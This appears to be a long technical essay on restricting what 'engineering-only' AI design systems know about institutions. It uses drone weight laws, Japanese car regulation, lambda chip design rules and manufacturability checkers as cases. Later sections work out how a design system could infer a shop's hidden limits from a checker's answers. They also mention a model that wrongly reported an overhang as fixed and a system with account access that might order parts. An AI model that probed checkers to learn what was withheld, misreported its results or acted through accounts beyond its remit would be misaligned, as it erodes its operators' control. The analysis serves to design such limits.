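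A practical catalogue may also contain judgements about companies. *onepot CORE* (2026) describes a catalogue of molecules that an automated laboratory can make. A diverse stock of building blocks would have cost tens of millions of dollars, so the laboratory's operators combined the stock lists of several American suppliers they trusted after checking each one's performance. They also added prices and a measure of supplier risk. That measure has less to do with chemistry than anything in the Leiden list, but the operators could apply it after the design system had finished, as a filter or a surcharge.

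### From molecules to machines

If the Leiden result held for mechanical parts, it would considerably strengthen the case for engineering-only AI. A developer could give the system a small, fixed stock list and lose only a modest share of possible designs. The list would also be short enough to audit, as Drexler wanted. At ten seconds per entry, checking the Leiden list would take under 17 hours, while checking the commercial one would take five and a half years without a break.

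A modest machine shop with general-purpose machines can make many parts without the ideal starting material. For example, it can mill down thicker plate or turn an unusual pin from ordinary bar. The main drawbacks are extra time and wasted material.

However, the Leiden comparison changed only the starting materials, and the planning program could use the same reactions in both cases. The rocket mount tested something else, because its suppliers differed in their processes and prices. Losing a milling machine is more like losing a type of reaction than losing a starting material. Chemistry seems to tolerate some losses of that kind too. Guo and colleagues allowed only two common types of reaction in their laboratory test, and estimated that one could still give about 3.2 billion products in a single step and the other about 300 million. Few machining operations combine with standard stock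 in so many useful ways.

A longer route can also make a machined part worse, or put it out of tolerance, because the part can pick up a small error each time someone clamps it in a new position. By contrast, a purified molecule is identical whether it took three reactions or five. Extra steps matter more when making many parts. A laboratory testing a drug candidate may need only a few milligrams, once, and can put up with two extra reactions, while a factory making 100,000 brackets pays for an extra operation on every one.

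The largest difference between machines and drug molecules may be that machines have many parts. With the Leiden stock, the planning program solved about 86% as many targets as it did with the commercial stock. If a small workshop could likewise make 86% of the custom parts that a large supplier could, and a machine needed ten of them, the workshop would have about a 22% chance of being able to make all ten, assuming the chances were independent. That figure is too low for a new design, because an engineer can replace an awkward part with an easier one, just as the generator trained for the Leiden stock found thousands of candidates that suited that stock. But a replacement part still has to fit the parts around it, whereas a drug molecule has to fit its target protein but not other molecules made in the same workshop.

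An equivalent experiment for machining would take several thousand parts from a public CAD collection, plan how to make each one with the tools and stock of a small shop and then of a large one, and count the successes for each shop. Chemists can run their version cheaply because their planning software is free and suppliers publish their stock lists. Machining software would also have to work out how to clamp each part, whether a cutter can reach every surface and how much error each operation adds. The verdicts that Ballegeer and Benoit proposed collecting from many factories would be a useful check on its results. Until such a test is done, a 12-point loss is a reasonable guess for simple single parts but probably too optimistic for whole machines.

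## Regulatory categories that shape products

DJI, the Chinese company that makes many of the most popular camera drones, keeps several models just under 250 g because owners of heavier drones face more paperwork in the United States and much of Europe. This limit comes from aviation law, but it affects the product as much as a supplier's stock sizes do, even though a workshop that can build a 249 g drone can also build a 260 g one.

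### Where 250 grams came from

In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked a task force which small drones it should exempt from registration. The 25 members included DJI, Amazon, Walmart and an association of police chiefs. According to the FAA's *Task Force Recommendations Final Report* (2015), they worked backwards from a drone falling on someone's head. They took 80 joules as the energy at which such a blow has a 30% chance of killing. A falling object stops speeding up once air resistance equals its weight, so the mass m that lands with energy E is:

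m = √(E × ρ × S × C / g)

Here ρ is the density of air, S is the area the drone presents to the air, C is its drag coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The task force assumed an area of 0.02 m² and a drag coefficient of 0.3. The formula gives 245 g, which the task force stated as 250 g.

Other reasonable assumptions would have given a different number. For example, doubling the drag coefficient raises it to about 350 g. *Defining a Lowest Risk UAS Category* (2017) objects that the inputs came from very old estimates of risk at missile ranges and of the lethality of shrapnel. The law firm Kaplan Kirsch notes that the task force left out collisions with other aircraft because it lacked data and time. A designer who knew all the physics could not have predicted 250 g without also knowing these choices.

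Japan set its regulatory weight threshold for drones at 200 g. When DJI launched the 249 g Mavic Mini in 2019, it also made a 199 g version for Japan, which the company said customers there could fly "immediately without any registration" (The Drone Girl, 2019). The two versions were the same size, but the South China Morning Post reports that the Japanese one had a smaller battery and a shorter flight time, and that DJI confirmed it had made the model to fit the regulations.

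### Measuring the effect on cars

The evidence from drones is limited to a few products and a company's own account, but the evidence from cars is statistical. Japan sets fuel-economy targets by weight, and the targets fall in steps as weight increases. Under the older of two recent standards, the target was 13 km per litre for a car just below 1,520 kg and 10.5 for a car at 1,520 kg. Each company had to meet the sales-weighted average of its cars' targets, so adding a few kilograms to one model could make it easier for the company's whole range to comply.

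Two economists, Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for signs that carmakers had done this. Their data covered every version of every new car sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, and they counted versions rather than sales. The difficulty is that nobody can observe how much the cars would have weighed without the steps. They estimated it as follows:

1. They sorted the cars into 10 kg bins and counted each bin.
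2. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts, ignoring the bins that began at a step.
3. They subtracted the curve from the actual count at each step to get the excess.
4. The excess cars had to come from somewhere, so they raised the curve over the lighter weights below each step until the total matched the real number of cars. They repeated the calculation until the results settled.
5. They compared the weights where cars were missing with the weight at the step, which gave the average increase.

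At 1,520 kg the curve predicts about 104 cars, but there were about 389, or 3.75 times as many. At 2,020 kg there were 8.5 times as many as predicted, though the predicted number was much smaller. Overall, Ito and Sallee estimated that carmakers had made about 10% of vehicles heavier, by an average of 110 kg. In the journal version (2018), they also concluded that weight increased in response to the regulation.

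When the government introduced new steps in 2009, the excess cars appeared at the new weights, which is the best evidence that the rule caused the clusters. The size of the increase depends more on assumptions. Ito and Sallee assumed that no car had moved up by more than one step, which probably makes their estimate too low. They also compared the rule with an equally strict standard that ignores weight, rather than with no standard.

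The extra weight worked against the rule's purpose, because heavier cars burn more fuel. They are also more dangerous to people outside them, and Ito and Sallee roughly estimate the resulting loss at $1 billion a year.

### Kei cars

Japan's kei cars are a class of very small cars with their own tax and insurance rules. To qualify, a car must stay within limits on length, width, height and engine size. The government has raised the limits several times, and manufacturers have followed them closely. The first two rows below describe versions of the Daihatsu Leeza, and the last describes the Suzuki Kei.

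| Period of the limits | Engine limit | Actual engine | Length limit | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1989 | 550 cc | 547 cc | 3,200 mm | 3,195 mm |
| 1990–1998 | 660 cc | 659 cc | 3,300 mm | 3,295 mm |
| Since October 1998 | 660 cc | 657 cc | 3,400 mm | 3,395 mm |

A 657 cc engine has no particular combustion advantage. Subaru built one engine family in 547, 658 and 758 cc versions, the largest of which is too big for a kei car. The kei limits don't determine every dimension. The Subaru R1, a two-door kei car from 2005, was 115 mm under the legal limit in length but only 5 mm under in width.

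Kei cars must also meet the fuel-economy standard, so two sets of rules apply to the same vehicle. Ito and Sallee found that, under the older standard, about twice as many kei cars as expected weighed 830 kg, one of the standard's weight steps.

### What a model would learn

A design model trained on these products would learn that small drones often weigh 249 g and that many small Japanese engines displace about 658 cc. It could reproduce both numbers without representing a regulator, a register or a tax. Such a model has institutional knowledge only in the weakest sense that matters for training, which is that its parameters favour certain values.

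The model could easily treat such a value, wrongly, as an engineering optimum. Many designs do have a best mass. In the simplest theory of hovering, with the rotors unchanged, the power a drone needs grows with its total mass to the power of 1.5. Its flight time is then proportional to b/(a + b)^1.5, where b is the battery's mass and a is the mass of everything else, and it peaks when the battery weighs twice as much as the rest of the drone. A model trained on a thousand drones at 249 g might treat that mass as a similar peak.

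The same theory shows that they probably don't. If a drone weighs 150 g without its battery, flight time rises smoothly past a total weight of 250 g and peaks at 450 g, with a 300 g battery. Replacing a 100 g battery with a 150 g one would extend the flight by about 14%, ignoring any stronger motors or frame it needed.

The shape of a cluster can also suggest whether physics or law produced it. Performance is nearly flat around a physical optimum, so products should scatter on both sides of it, whereas a legal limit produces a pile on one side and a gap on the other. A capable system with dated records could also notice that most of the weights at which Japanese cars cluster changed after 2009, although the physics of cars did not, and might infer that somebody had set them. A system good enough to avoid mistaking these weights for engineering optima may therefore also be able to suspect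 that a regulator exists.

### When the rule changes

After Japan's 2009 change, a system that had learned only the cluster would have kept designing cars to a weight that no longer had any regulatory advantage. The old step at 1,520 kg disappeared, and the nearest new ones were at 1,430 and 1,540 kg. A car still designed to weigh 1,520 kg would have a target of 14.4 km per litre. It could lose 90 kg and keep the same target, or gain 20 kg and have an easier one of 13.2.

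On 20 June 2022, Japan also lowered the weight limit for its drone exemption from 200 g to 100 g. The transport ministry's *Handbook for Unmanned Aircraft Registration* (MLIT, 2022) explains that drones under 200 g had improved and that some could now fly stably outdoors. When the government announced the change, DroneXL (2020) pointed out that the 199 g Mavic Mini would then count as a full drone. Its owners would still have the small battery but lose the exemption that had justified it. The success of capable drones just under the limit may have helped to lower it.

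The UK lowered its weight threshold for drones from 250 g to 100 g on 1 January 2026. DroneXL (2026) describes a draft from the EU's aviation regulator that would make the same change for training, registration and Remote ID, a radio signal that identifies a drone in flight. The first EU changes could take effect in mid-2028. Most camera drones under 250 g already need a registered operator in the EU.

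The task force's formula would not have predicted this, because on its assumptions a falling 100 g drone lands with about 13 joules, a sixth of the energy used to set the American limit. The European Commission's plan, as quoted in DroneLife (2026), gives a different reason, which is to strengthen "the identification and accountability of drone operations" after recent security incidents.

### Three ways to handle a threshold

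A developer who wants legal products from an engineering-only system could give it the threshold as an unexplained constraint, have a person check compliance afterwards, or teach it the rule.

| Remedy | Rework | Knowledge revealed | When the rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained constraint | Little, if the limit is stated carefully | A number and what it applies to | An operator edits the number |
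| Later human check | Anything from a sticker to a new design | Nothing at first, but repeated verdicts reveal the limit | The checker applies the new rule |
| Teaching the rule | Little | Who regulates, whom they regulate and how they enforce it | An operator supplies the new text, or retrains the model |

A drone's design requirements might include "total mass no more than 250 g" without explaining why. Engineers often receive requirements like this, for reasons as ordinary as the size of a shipping box, so this one would not stand out. The word "total" matters because the FAA task force counted the payload and everything else on board. A system that left the camera out of the total could produce an illegal design.

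Manufacturing variation also matters. DroneXL (2025) reports that DJI lists the weight of its Mini 5 Pro as 249.9 g, plus or minus 4 g. If the variation is symmetrical, nearly half of the drones could weigh more than 250 g. An operator who wanted every drone to comply would have to ask for a nominal weight of 246 g, which is harder to recognize as coming from a regulation than a round number is.

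With a fixed limit, the customer never sees the option of accepting the paperwork. Registering a first drone in Japan cost between 900 and 2,400 yen in 2022, according to MLIT, and some buyers would gladly pay that for a longer flight, even with the added cost of Remote ID. The operator can run the system once with the limit and once without it, then show the customer both designs.

Stepped rules are harder to pass on safely. If the operator gives the system Japan's old table of weights and fuel-economy targets without explaining it, a good optimiser would find that a 1,450 kg car gets an easier target by gaining 70 kg, and might add the weight. Explaining the rule's purpose would not reliably prevent this, because the carmakers presumably knew the purpose and added weight anyway. It would be better for a person to work out what the company's whole range requires, then give the system one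 fuel-economy target for the car.

Checking compliance late works well for features that can be added at the end. Japan requires drones under 25 kg to display a registration number in characters at least 3 mm high, and a sticker is enough. An external unit can provide Remote ID, although it adds mass. Limits on mass and width are much harder to meet late because they affect the whole design. Removing 20 g from a finished drone may require a smaller battery or a thinner frame, and narrowing a car by 20 mm to fit the kei limit could affect the seats, axles and doors.

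The check also lets the system work out the limit. If the system knows only that the limit lies between 100 and 500 g, it can submit a design in the middle and use each verdict to halve the range, which locates the limit to within a gram after nine verdicts. Resetting the system between tasks, as Drexler proposed, would erase what it had learned, but it would then repeat the same mistakes. Telling it the limit takes less effort and reveals nothing it couldn't learn from nine verdicts.

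Teaching the system the rule gives it the most freedom to weigh one category against another and to handle cases the operator did not foresee, but it also reveals far more about people. The European draft covers owners, training courses and identifying drones by radio, and it would stop a drone with Remote ID from taking off until someone had entered a valid registration number. A system meant to know nothing about institutions would learn from it how the authorities connect a machine to a person. The operator can instead turn much of this into plain requirements, such as "include a transmitter that broadcasts position once a second".

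Plain requirements can also cover limits that are not in any statute. For many years, Japanese manufacturers kept kei cars to 47 kW under an informal agreement. Teaching a system only the law would leave out this limit, but an operator could add "no more than 47 kW" to the request.

All of this depends on the operator knowing which weight limit to give the design system. A company that starts designing a drone for Europe now cannot be sure whether the important limit will be 250 g or 100 g when the drone goes on sale, but it can ask the system for one design at each weight and choose which to build once the regulators have decided.

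## Chip design rules that work across factories

In the autumn of 1979, 124 students and researchers at 12 American universities designed computer chips using two pages of rules that were not specific to any factory. Hewlett-Packard made the chips, and they were sent to the designers 29 days after the design deadline. This project is probably the best historical test of whether people can design for a manufacturer they know almost nothing about.

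A chip is a stack of patterned layers on a slice of silicon. The designer draws the shapes for each layer, together called the layout, and the factory prints them one layer at a time. Printed edges and whole layers end up slightly out of place. Design rules set minimum widths, gaps and overlaps so that the circuit works despite these errors, much as a machine shop's rules set minimum corner radii and wall thicknesses.

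### From forty pages to two

The short rules came from Lynn Conway, a computer scientist at Xerox's PARC laboratory, and Carver Mead, a physicist at Caltech. Conway (2012), in *Reminiscences of the VLSI Revolution*, recalls that factories wrote a new rule book for each process, often 40 pages or more, so engineers could fit circuits into the least possible space. Factories also differed in their alignment marks, test patterns and paperwork. People outside semiconductor companies found it nearly impossible to get a prototype made.

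Mead had already simplified the rules for students by rounding up the widths and gaps, but each simplified set still applied to only one process. In early 1977 Conway realised that the rules could be ratios instead of lengths. She took the largest of a process's minimum widths, gaps and overlaps, called half of it lambda (λ), and expressed every rule as a multiple of λ. In a process where λ is 3 micrometres (µm), a line 2λ wide is 6 µm across. If the factory improves and λ falls to 2.5 µm, the same drawing gives a 5 µm line.

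In *Simplified Design Rules for VLSI Layouts* (1981), Richard Lyon, a colleague at PARC, explained where the multiples come from. He treated λ as a limit on two errors: how far a printed width can differ from the drawn one, and how far one layer can be out of line with another. In the worst case the errors add up, and edges on different layers move 2λ relative to each other. Most of the rules follow from the principles that a shift of less than 2λ should not obviously break the circuit and a shift of less than 1λ should not make it noticeably worse.

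### One transistor in lambda

A transistor is a switch. In the process Lyon describes, one forms wherever a strip of polysilicon, called the gate, crosses a strip of chemically treated silicon, called diffusion. The voltage on the gate controls whether current can flow along the diffusion.

In the smallest transistor, both strips are 2λ wide. The gate has to extend 2λ beyond each side of the diffusion, because if it stopped short of the edge, current could flow around its end and the transistor would never turn off. The diffusion has to extend 2λ on either side of the gate so that current can enter and leave. Together, the strips form a cross measuring 6λ by 6λ.

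To connect metal wires, the designer adds a contact hole 2λ square at each end of the diffusion. Each hole must be 2λ from the gate and have a 1λ border of diffusion around it. The gap, hole and outer border add 5λ on each side of the 2λ gate, so the diffusion is now 12λ long, or 30 µm with the 1979 value of λ, 2.5 µm.

Neighbouring strips also need space between them:

| Layer | Minimum width | Minimum gap | Reason for going above 2λ |
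|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 2λ | 2λ | |
| Diffusion | 2λ | 3λ | Current can leak between neighbours through the silicon |
| Metal | 3λ | 3λ | The metal has to cross bumps left by the layers below |

The multiples of λ come mostly from physics, but Lyon says that Mead and Conway chose 3λ for metal partly to match how cautious the industry usually was.

Conway's students at MIT checked their layouts by hand in 1978, and the following year Clark Baker, a graduate student there, wrote a program to do it. Design rule checking is simple in principle. To find metal narrower than 3λ, for example, a program can shrink every metal shape by 1.4λ on all sides and then expand it again. A strip 2.5λ wide disappears when shrunk, so expanding can't restore it, while a 3λ strip survives. Expanding the shapes first finds gaps that are too small, because shapes too close together merge. To find the transistors,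 the program looks for places where polysilicon overlaps diffusion.

### MOSIS as translator

The first big trial was the MIT course in 1978, which produced 19 projects. One student, Guy Steele, designed a complete microprocessor that failed only because of three small wiring errors. The 1979 run had 82 projects, including a graphics chip by Jim Clark, who later founded the computer company Silicon Graphics. These runs are good evidence that outsiders can design chips from two pages of rules. They are weaker evidence that a layout can move between companies, because the same Hewlett-Packard laboratory made the chips both times, with λ at 3 µm and then 2.5 µm.

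The designers also needed someone to deal with the factory. Conway's team at PARC collected the files over the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, combined them, ordered the masks (the stencils used for printing), and cut up and packaged the finished chips. Mead would have preferred each university to deal with mask makers and factories itself. Conway thought this relied too much on "undocumented personal expertise" to work for a dozen universities at once, so she wanted a central service to hold the institutional knowledge.

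In 1981 that service became MOSIS, run by the University of Southern California with US defence funding. MOSIS later issued its own λ rules, called SCMOS, for the newer kind of chip that most factories had begun to make. MOSIS (2002) describes them as a "nearly process- and metric-independent interface" to the factories it worked with. Designers drew generic layers with dimensions in λ and specified the process and feature size they wanted. MOSIS then converted the drawing into the real layers and dimensions of the manufacturer's process. For example, AMI and Agilent both had 0.5 µm processes for which MOSIS set λ at 0.35 µm, so the same basic layout could go to either company.

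Customers could also use a manufacturer's own rules, called native rules. MOSIS's *SCMOS Design Kits* warned that the two sets "cannot be mixed within a design", and that most non-standard options, such as transistors with a different switching voltage, were available only under native rules. MOSIS suggested native rules for customers who needed the smallest possible chip, precise control of analogue circuits or very large production runs.

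### The price of neutrality

MOSIS's tables give a rough measure of this drawback. The shortest gate that SCMOS rules allow is 2λ long. Ideally, this length would match the size in the process's name, such as 0.5 µm, but it was often longer. The table below shows how much longer it was under the original rules and two later revisions. It also draws on an earlier edition of MOSIS's rules.

| Process | Original rules | Sub-micron revision | Deep sub-micron revision |
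|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 µm | 0% | | |
| 1.2 µm | 0% | | |
| 0.8 µm | 25% | 0% | |
| 0.5 µm | 40% | 20% | |
| 0.35 µm | 43% | 14% | |
| 0.25 µm | | 20% | −4% |
| 0.18 µm | | 11% | 0% |

By this measure, neutral rules carried no penalty in the older processes, but the penalty then became large until MOSIS changed the rules. Longer gates make transistors slower, because electrons take at least 40% longer to cross a gate that is 40% longer. These are drawn lengths, though, and the factory can trim a gate during manufacture. The −4% also shows that a process's name only approximates the length of its shortest gate.

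The extra area these rules require is harder to estimate. *vxlib standard cell library description* documents a free collection of cells (ready-made layouts of simple logic circuits). It estimates that a generic 0.13 µm process would need a λ of about 0.065 µm for MOSIS's deep sub-micron rules, but only 0.055 µm for the vxlib rules. The same drawing would cover 40% more area at the larger value. However, both sets of rules are scalable, so this comparison doesn't show how much more area they need than one factory's own rules.

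Most of the difference comes from the rule for how far the gate must extend beyond the diffusion. The process requires about 0.18 µm. MOSIS's rule is 2.5λ, which gives only 0.14 µm when λ is 0.055 µm, so the whole layout has to grow to make that one overlap long enough. The vxlib rule is 4λ, which is more than enough.

A fairer comparison uses pitch, the width of a line plus the gap to the next one, because pitch determines how tightly a designer can pack wires. *Design rules*, a set of tables on the same website, includes rules written directly for the 0.13 µm process. The last column below assumes that the circuit's length and width both grow with the pitch.

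| Rules | λ | Pitch of metal wires | Extra area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written directly for 0.13 µm | | 0.36 µm | 0% |
| vsclib, a denser relative of vxlib | 0.055 µm | 0.385 µm | 14% |
| MOSIS deep sub-micron | 0.065 µm | 0.39 µm | 17% |
| MOSIS deep sub-micron | 0.07 µm | 0.42 µm | 36% |
| vxlib | 0.055 µm | 0.44 µm | 49% |

The values in the gate table in *Design rules* give identical pitches for neighbouring gates. I include two values for MOSIS because the website gives 0.065 µm in one place and 0.07 µm in another. vxlib has the widest pitch in the table despite its smaller λ, so the 40% figure doesn't mean MOSIS's rules produce larger chips.

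*Library-Cell Design*, a chip-design textbook chapter reproduced on MCADCafe, reports similar penalties for a related method, in which the designer draws simple sticks and software adds the dimensions for a particular process. The resulting layout takes up 10% to 20% more area than a hand-drawn one, or 5% to 10% more after software compacts it. Most such systems also forbid diagonal lines, which adds another 5% to 15%. Together, these increases make the layout 10% to 38% larger.

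A penalty of 10% to 40% seems reasonable, though none of the figures behind this estimate comes from comparing the same chip made under both kinds of rule. Drawing style can matter more. A basic logic gate takes up 73% more area in vxlib than in vsclib, largely because vxlib leaves extra room to make drawing easier.

Conway argued that compaction was hardly worth the effort when the number of transistors that fit in a given area doubled about every two years. At that rate, using 36% more area puts a design about 11 months behind. A student or a small company could easily accept that, especially if simpler rules saved several months of drawing, but a company selling millions of chips would pay for the extra silicon in every one.

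### Why one number stopped being enough

A single λ works only if all features shrink at the same rate. By the 1990s some were shrinking more slowly than others, so MOSIS raised their multiples, which allowed a smaller λ for everything else. For instance, the first revision doubled the gap between certain regions called wells from 9λ to 18λ, and the second increased the gap between wires in the second metal layer from 3λ to 4λ.

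Newer processes also brought rules beyond line width and spacing. Factories had begun to polish each layer flat, which works properly only if the features are spread fairly evenly across the chip, so designers had to keep the density of each layer within limits. Long pieces of metal could also collect electric charge during manufacture and damage the thin insulation under a gate, so another rule limits the area of exposed conductor relative to the area of the gate. That limit depends on how much charge each factory's equipment produces.

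Sometimes two factories allowed different structures. Designers could stack one vertical connection directly on top of another in AMI's 0.5 µm process but not in Agilent's, although MOSIS gave both the same λ. A layout with stacked connections could therefore go to AMI but not to Agilent, whatever the value of λ.

Some features, such as the metal pads that connect a chip to its package, had never scaled. The pads were about 100 µm across in Lyon's rules because someone had to attach a wire to each one. EDACafe's *CMOS Design Rules* notes that tables of λ rules still gave pad sizes in microns for this reason.

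The smallest process on MOSIS's SCMOS lists was 0.18 µm, but the rules are still used in teaching. *TinyFlow Design Rules Manual (v0.3)* (Tiwari, 2026) adapts the deep sub-micron version for a course at Cornell University.

### Process design kits

Commercial designers now work from a process design kit, a package of files that a foundry (a factory that makes chips for other companies) provides for one process. It typically contains the layers, the design rules in a format that checking software can read, and models for simulating transistors. Many kits also include a library of cells. Designers can therefore use everything the process offers, but they usually have to redo the layout if they change foundry.

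Foundries usually require customers to sign a confidentiality agreement before seeing a kit. The secrecy can extend to who made a library. *Selection of standard cell library densities* compares how tightly different cell libraries pack circuits, but omits some foundries' names because its author had signed such agreements. According to MCADCafe, foundries' rules were similar because most foundries used the same equipment, and only a few details prevented designs from moving between them.

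Open kits remove the secrecy, but a designer who follows one closely still gets a layout for one factory. A freely licensed file by Edwards (2020), for example, describes a 130 nm (0.13 µm) process at the American foundry SkyWater. Even this early version is 4,256 lines long, compared with two pages for the original λ rules, although not every line is a design rule.

Any large collection of public code is likely to include open kits, so a developer who wanted to exclude them from an engineering-only AI system would have to filter them out. Confidential kits are mostly absent from such collections, but the operator would need the foundry's permission to supply one to the system.

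### What AI chip-design tools are given

Language models used in chip design in 2025 and 2026 mostly work above the level of layout. They write code in a language such as Verilog, which describes what a circuit should do without specifying any widths or gaps. Conventional software then chooses cells from the kit's library, arranges them and connects them with wires. The model doesn't need the foundry's rules to write this code, although engineers may give it results from later steps, such as the circuit's speed or area.

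Verilog code for ordinary digital logic moves between foundries fairly well. Engineers rerun the design software with the new foundry's design kit, then check the speed and power of the new layout. Memory blocks usually need replacing, and analogue circuits often need redesigning, because their behaviour depends on the exact properties of each transistor. Lyon warned in 1981 that analogue designers might need a cooperative factory of their own. AI tools that draw layouts directly need the foundry's rules, or at least a checker that applies them.

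Designers can still work without knowing the factory, but they now do it by leaving out dimensions instead of using generous ones. In both cases the drawing or code contains almost no information about who will make the chip, because someone adds it later. With λ rules, MOSIS did this. Its staff had to know each manufacturer's layers, choose a value of λ for each process and revise the rules when they stopped fitting. Today the foundry writes much of this knowledge into the kit, and engineers apply it with software.

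An engineering-only system could take the designer's place in either arrangement. The MOSIS version would be easier to audit, since the model would need only a few pages of rules, but someone outside the model would have to do the work MOSIS did. The MOSIS version would also be harder to copy in machining. Chip factories were similar enough that one number could summarise most of their differences, whereas machine shops differ in how far their cutters reach, how many directions they can cut from and how large a part they can hold.

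## Asking an outside checker whether a design can be built

MOSIS translated each drawing after the designer had finished it. A developer could instead connect the design system to a manufacturability oracle, a separate checker that reports whether a shop can build a proposed design, or at what cost. Chip designers already use rule-checking programs in this way, and the evaluators in Drexler's scheme could do the same for machined parts. For the bracket, the exchange might go as follows:

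1. The design system draws a pocket 30 mm deep with 1 mm inside corners.
2. The checker, which holds the shop's list of cutters, finds none that is both thin enough for the corners and long enough for the pocket.
3. It returns an answer, which could be anything from "no" to "make the corner radius at least 3 mm".
4. The design system changes the drawing, confirms that the bracket is still strong enough and submits it again. This continues until the checker accepts the design or the system runs out of attempts.

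The list of cutters stays in the checker, but the design system can work out parts of it from the checker's answers, which depend on the list.

### What the answers give away

Suppose a shop's minimum wall thickness is somewhere between 0.1 and 5.0 mm, and the checker answers only yes or no. A shop that can make a wall of one thickness can also make any thicker wall, so the system can halve the range with each question. The range contains 98 steps of 0.05 mm, and seven answers can distinguish up to 128, so seven questions are enough to locate the limit to within 0.05 mm.

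Finding forty independent limits of this kind would take about 280 questions. While testing one limit, the system can set the other 39 features to 5.0 mm, where they are sure to pass. The answers fit into 35 bytes, about the size of 35 letters of text.

More detailed answers give the same information away faster:

| Answer | Most that one answer can reveal | Questions needed to locate forty limits |
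|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | About 280 |
| Name of one failing feature | 5.4 bits | At least 50 |
| Names of all failing features | 40 bits | 7 |
| Smallest repair for every failing feature | 265 bits | 1 |
| Price in whole pounds, up to £1,000 | 10 bits | Depends on how the shop sets prices |

If a checker names every failing feature, each design can test all forty limits at once, so seven designs are enough. If it suggests repairs, the system can learn every limit by submitting one part with every feature at 0.1 mm. Prices are harder to interpret because a single figure combines many facts. But if a supplier's price rises in a straight line with volume, two quotes determine the line. The thirteen trial parts in Chen and colleagues' system were queries of this sort.

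A system that needs only one buildable bracket has to learn much less. If one of the bracket's forty features is at fault, a bare "no" does not identify it. The system can find the fault in about six more questions by setting half the features to safe values, checking whether the answer changes, and continuing to halve the remaining candidates. A checker that names the feature saves those six questions and reveals no more than they would have. Withholding the name therefore slows ordinary design work without protecting much.

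### When limits depend on each other

Real limits are rarely single numbers. For example, the thinnest wall a shop can mill depends on the wall's height, the material and the tolerance. If each of these had ten possible values and the limit depended on them arbitrarily, there would be 1,000 separate limits to find, which would take about 7,000 questions for this one rule.

*Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) analyses an easier case, in which the rule adds up several measurements with different weights and compares the total with a threshold. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of measurements. Finding a first example on the rarer side of the threshold can take about 1/p additional questions, where p is that side's share of all designs. If only one random design in 1,000 is buildable, the system will have to submit about 1,000 on average before one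 passes.

Knowing the form of the rule reduces the number of questions the designer has to ask. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) gives an upper bound of about 1.7 × log₂ N questions for choosing among N candidate rules of this weighted kind, if the designer can submit any design. For a million candidates, that is 35 questions. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (2025) covers a rule that could weigh the measurements in any of D known ways. Testing each way separately takes about D × log n questions for n designs, but an algorithm that shares answers between them needs only about D + log n. With 40 candidate weightings and 100 designs, sharing answers reduces the number of questions from roughly 280 to 47, ignoring constant factors.

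Much of this structure comes from physics. A system that knows how a wall's stiffness depends on its height, thickness and material may only need to learn how much bending the shop will accept, a single number it can find with about seven questions. An engineering-only system that is very good at physics would therefore learn a shop's limits from fewer answers than a weaker one, which is a small instance of the inference problem that worried Drexler.

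### Checkers in CAD agents

Several AI agents already design or machine parts in a loop with a checker, but the checkers contain very different amounts of manufacturing knowledge. The checker in *CADSmith* (Barkley, Loghmani and Barati Farimani, 2026) contains almost none. It measures each solid exactly, and a second language model then compares the measurements and three rendered views with the customer's request. Of 100 parts, 88 passed on the first submission and the other 12 after one or two revisions.

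The average squared distance between the generated and intended surfaces was 28.37 for a single unaided attempt and 0.74 with the full loop. Removing the rendered views from the loop raised it to 18.19, because a part can have the right volume and overall dimensions but the wrong shape. One quadcopter frame passed every check even though small gaps between its arms and hub made it unsuitable for manufacture. Son and colleagues render 21 views, including cross-sections, which might have exposed the gaps.

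George, Keefe and colleagues (2026), in *AgentsCAD*, checked a model birdhouse for surfaces that overhang too far, which print badly on many 3D printers because they build parts in layers from the bottom up. A conventional program flagged two holes. A language model then made six calls to geometry tools to compare orientations for the part. The system laid the birdhouse on its side, which fixed one hole, and changed the other from a circle to a teardrop. A final check found no remaining overhangs.

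Without those tools, the language model confidently chose the wrong rotations. In one case it proposed turning a face by +45° when the correct angle was −30°, then reported that the overhang was gone. The checker therefore supplied both a rule about printers and geometry that the model could in principle have worked out.

*MillBill* (2026) includes the most manufacturing knowledge of the three. Its software contains a library of cutters, the limits of the milling machine, a test of whether each cutter and its holder can reach a surface, and a simulator that compares the machined part with the drawing. A language model proposes the operations and cutting settings, and the system keeps the best of at most three simulated attempts. The system plans how to mill a given part but does not redesign the part.

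On 100 parts, *MillBill* left 97.4% of the surface within 0.1 mm of the drawing. The best agent that wrote its own machining code, which used GPT-6 Astra, reached 94.3%. With the language model removed, *MillBill*'s software still reached 97.0%. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep machining knowledge out of a model, because the language model added only 0.4 percentage points and so can't have been essential. However, *MillBill* was not designed to keep that knowledge from its model, which can look up machining guidelines and choose from the tool library.

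### Quoting services

Customers can already buy something close to an outside manufacturability checker. According to Proto Labs' *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to American regulators, a customer uploads a CAD model, and software analyses its shape and helps create an interactive quotation with a price and manufacturability information. The company has analysed more than 18 million different part designs since 1999.

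Xometry's *Form 10-K* for the same year describes a similar service for a marketplace of independent suppliers. Its quoting engine returns prices, lead times and automatic advice on manufacturability. A total of 4,996 suppliers used the marketplace to make at least one product in 2025. A design system connected to the marketplace would not need information about each supplier.

Quotes can contain information about the buyer as well as the suppliers. Xometry uses AI to estimate how sensitive different customers and product categories are to price. A system that optimised its designs against these quotes might remove a feature because of what the company thinks the customer will pay, even if it costs almost nothing to make.

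The service also gets information from the designer. Proto Labs uses what it learns from each analysis to improve its checking software, and Xometry learns from quotes, orders and suppliers' performance. To get an answer, a designer would have to send a confidential design to an outside company before anyone had decided to make it. Customers also place orders through the same websites, so a design system with access to an account might be able to order parts. An operator could address this second problem by keeping control of the account and passing only the relevant part of each answer to the design system.

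### Consulting a checker and training against one

A design system can consult a checker without changing its own parameters. The answers stay in its working memory, and the operator can delete them when the task ends. If a developer instead trains the system with the checker's answers as rewards, each round adjusts the parameters to make accepted designs more likely, and deleting the conversation afterwards does not undo those changes.

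*TOOLCAD* (2026) trains a CAD agent in the second way. After each modelling step, the agent receives a reward based on the CAD engine's "success" or "fail" message. It receives another reward from a learned judge of the finished model. These rewards concern geometry, but a developer could also use a machine shop's verdicts as rewards.

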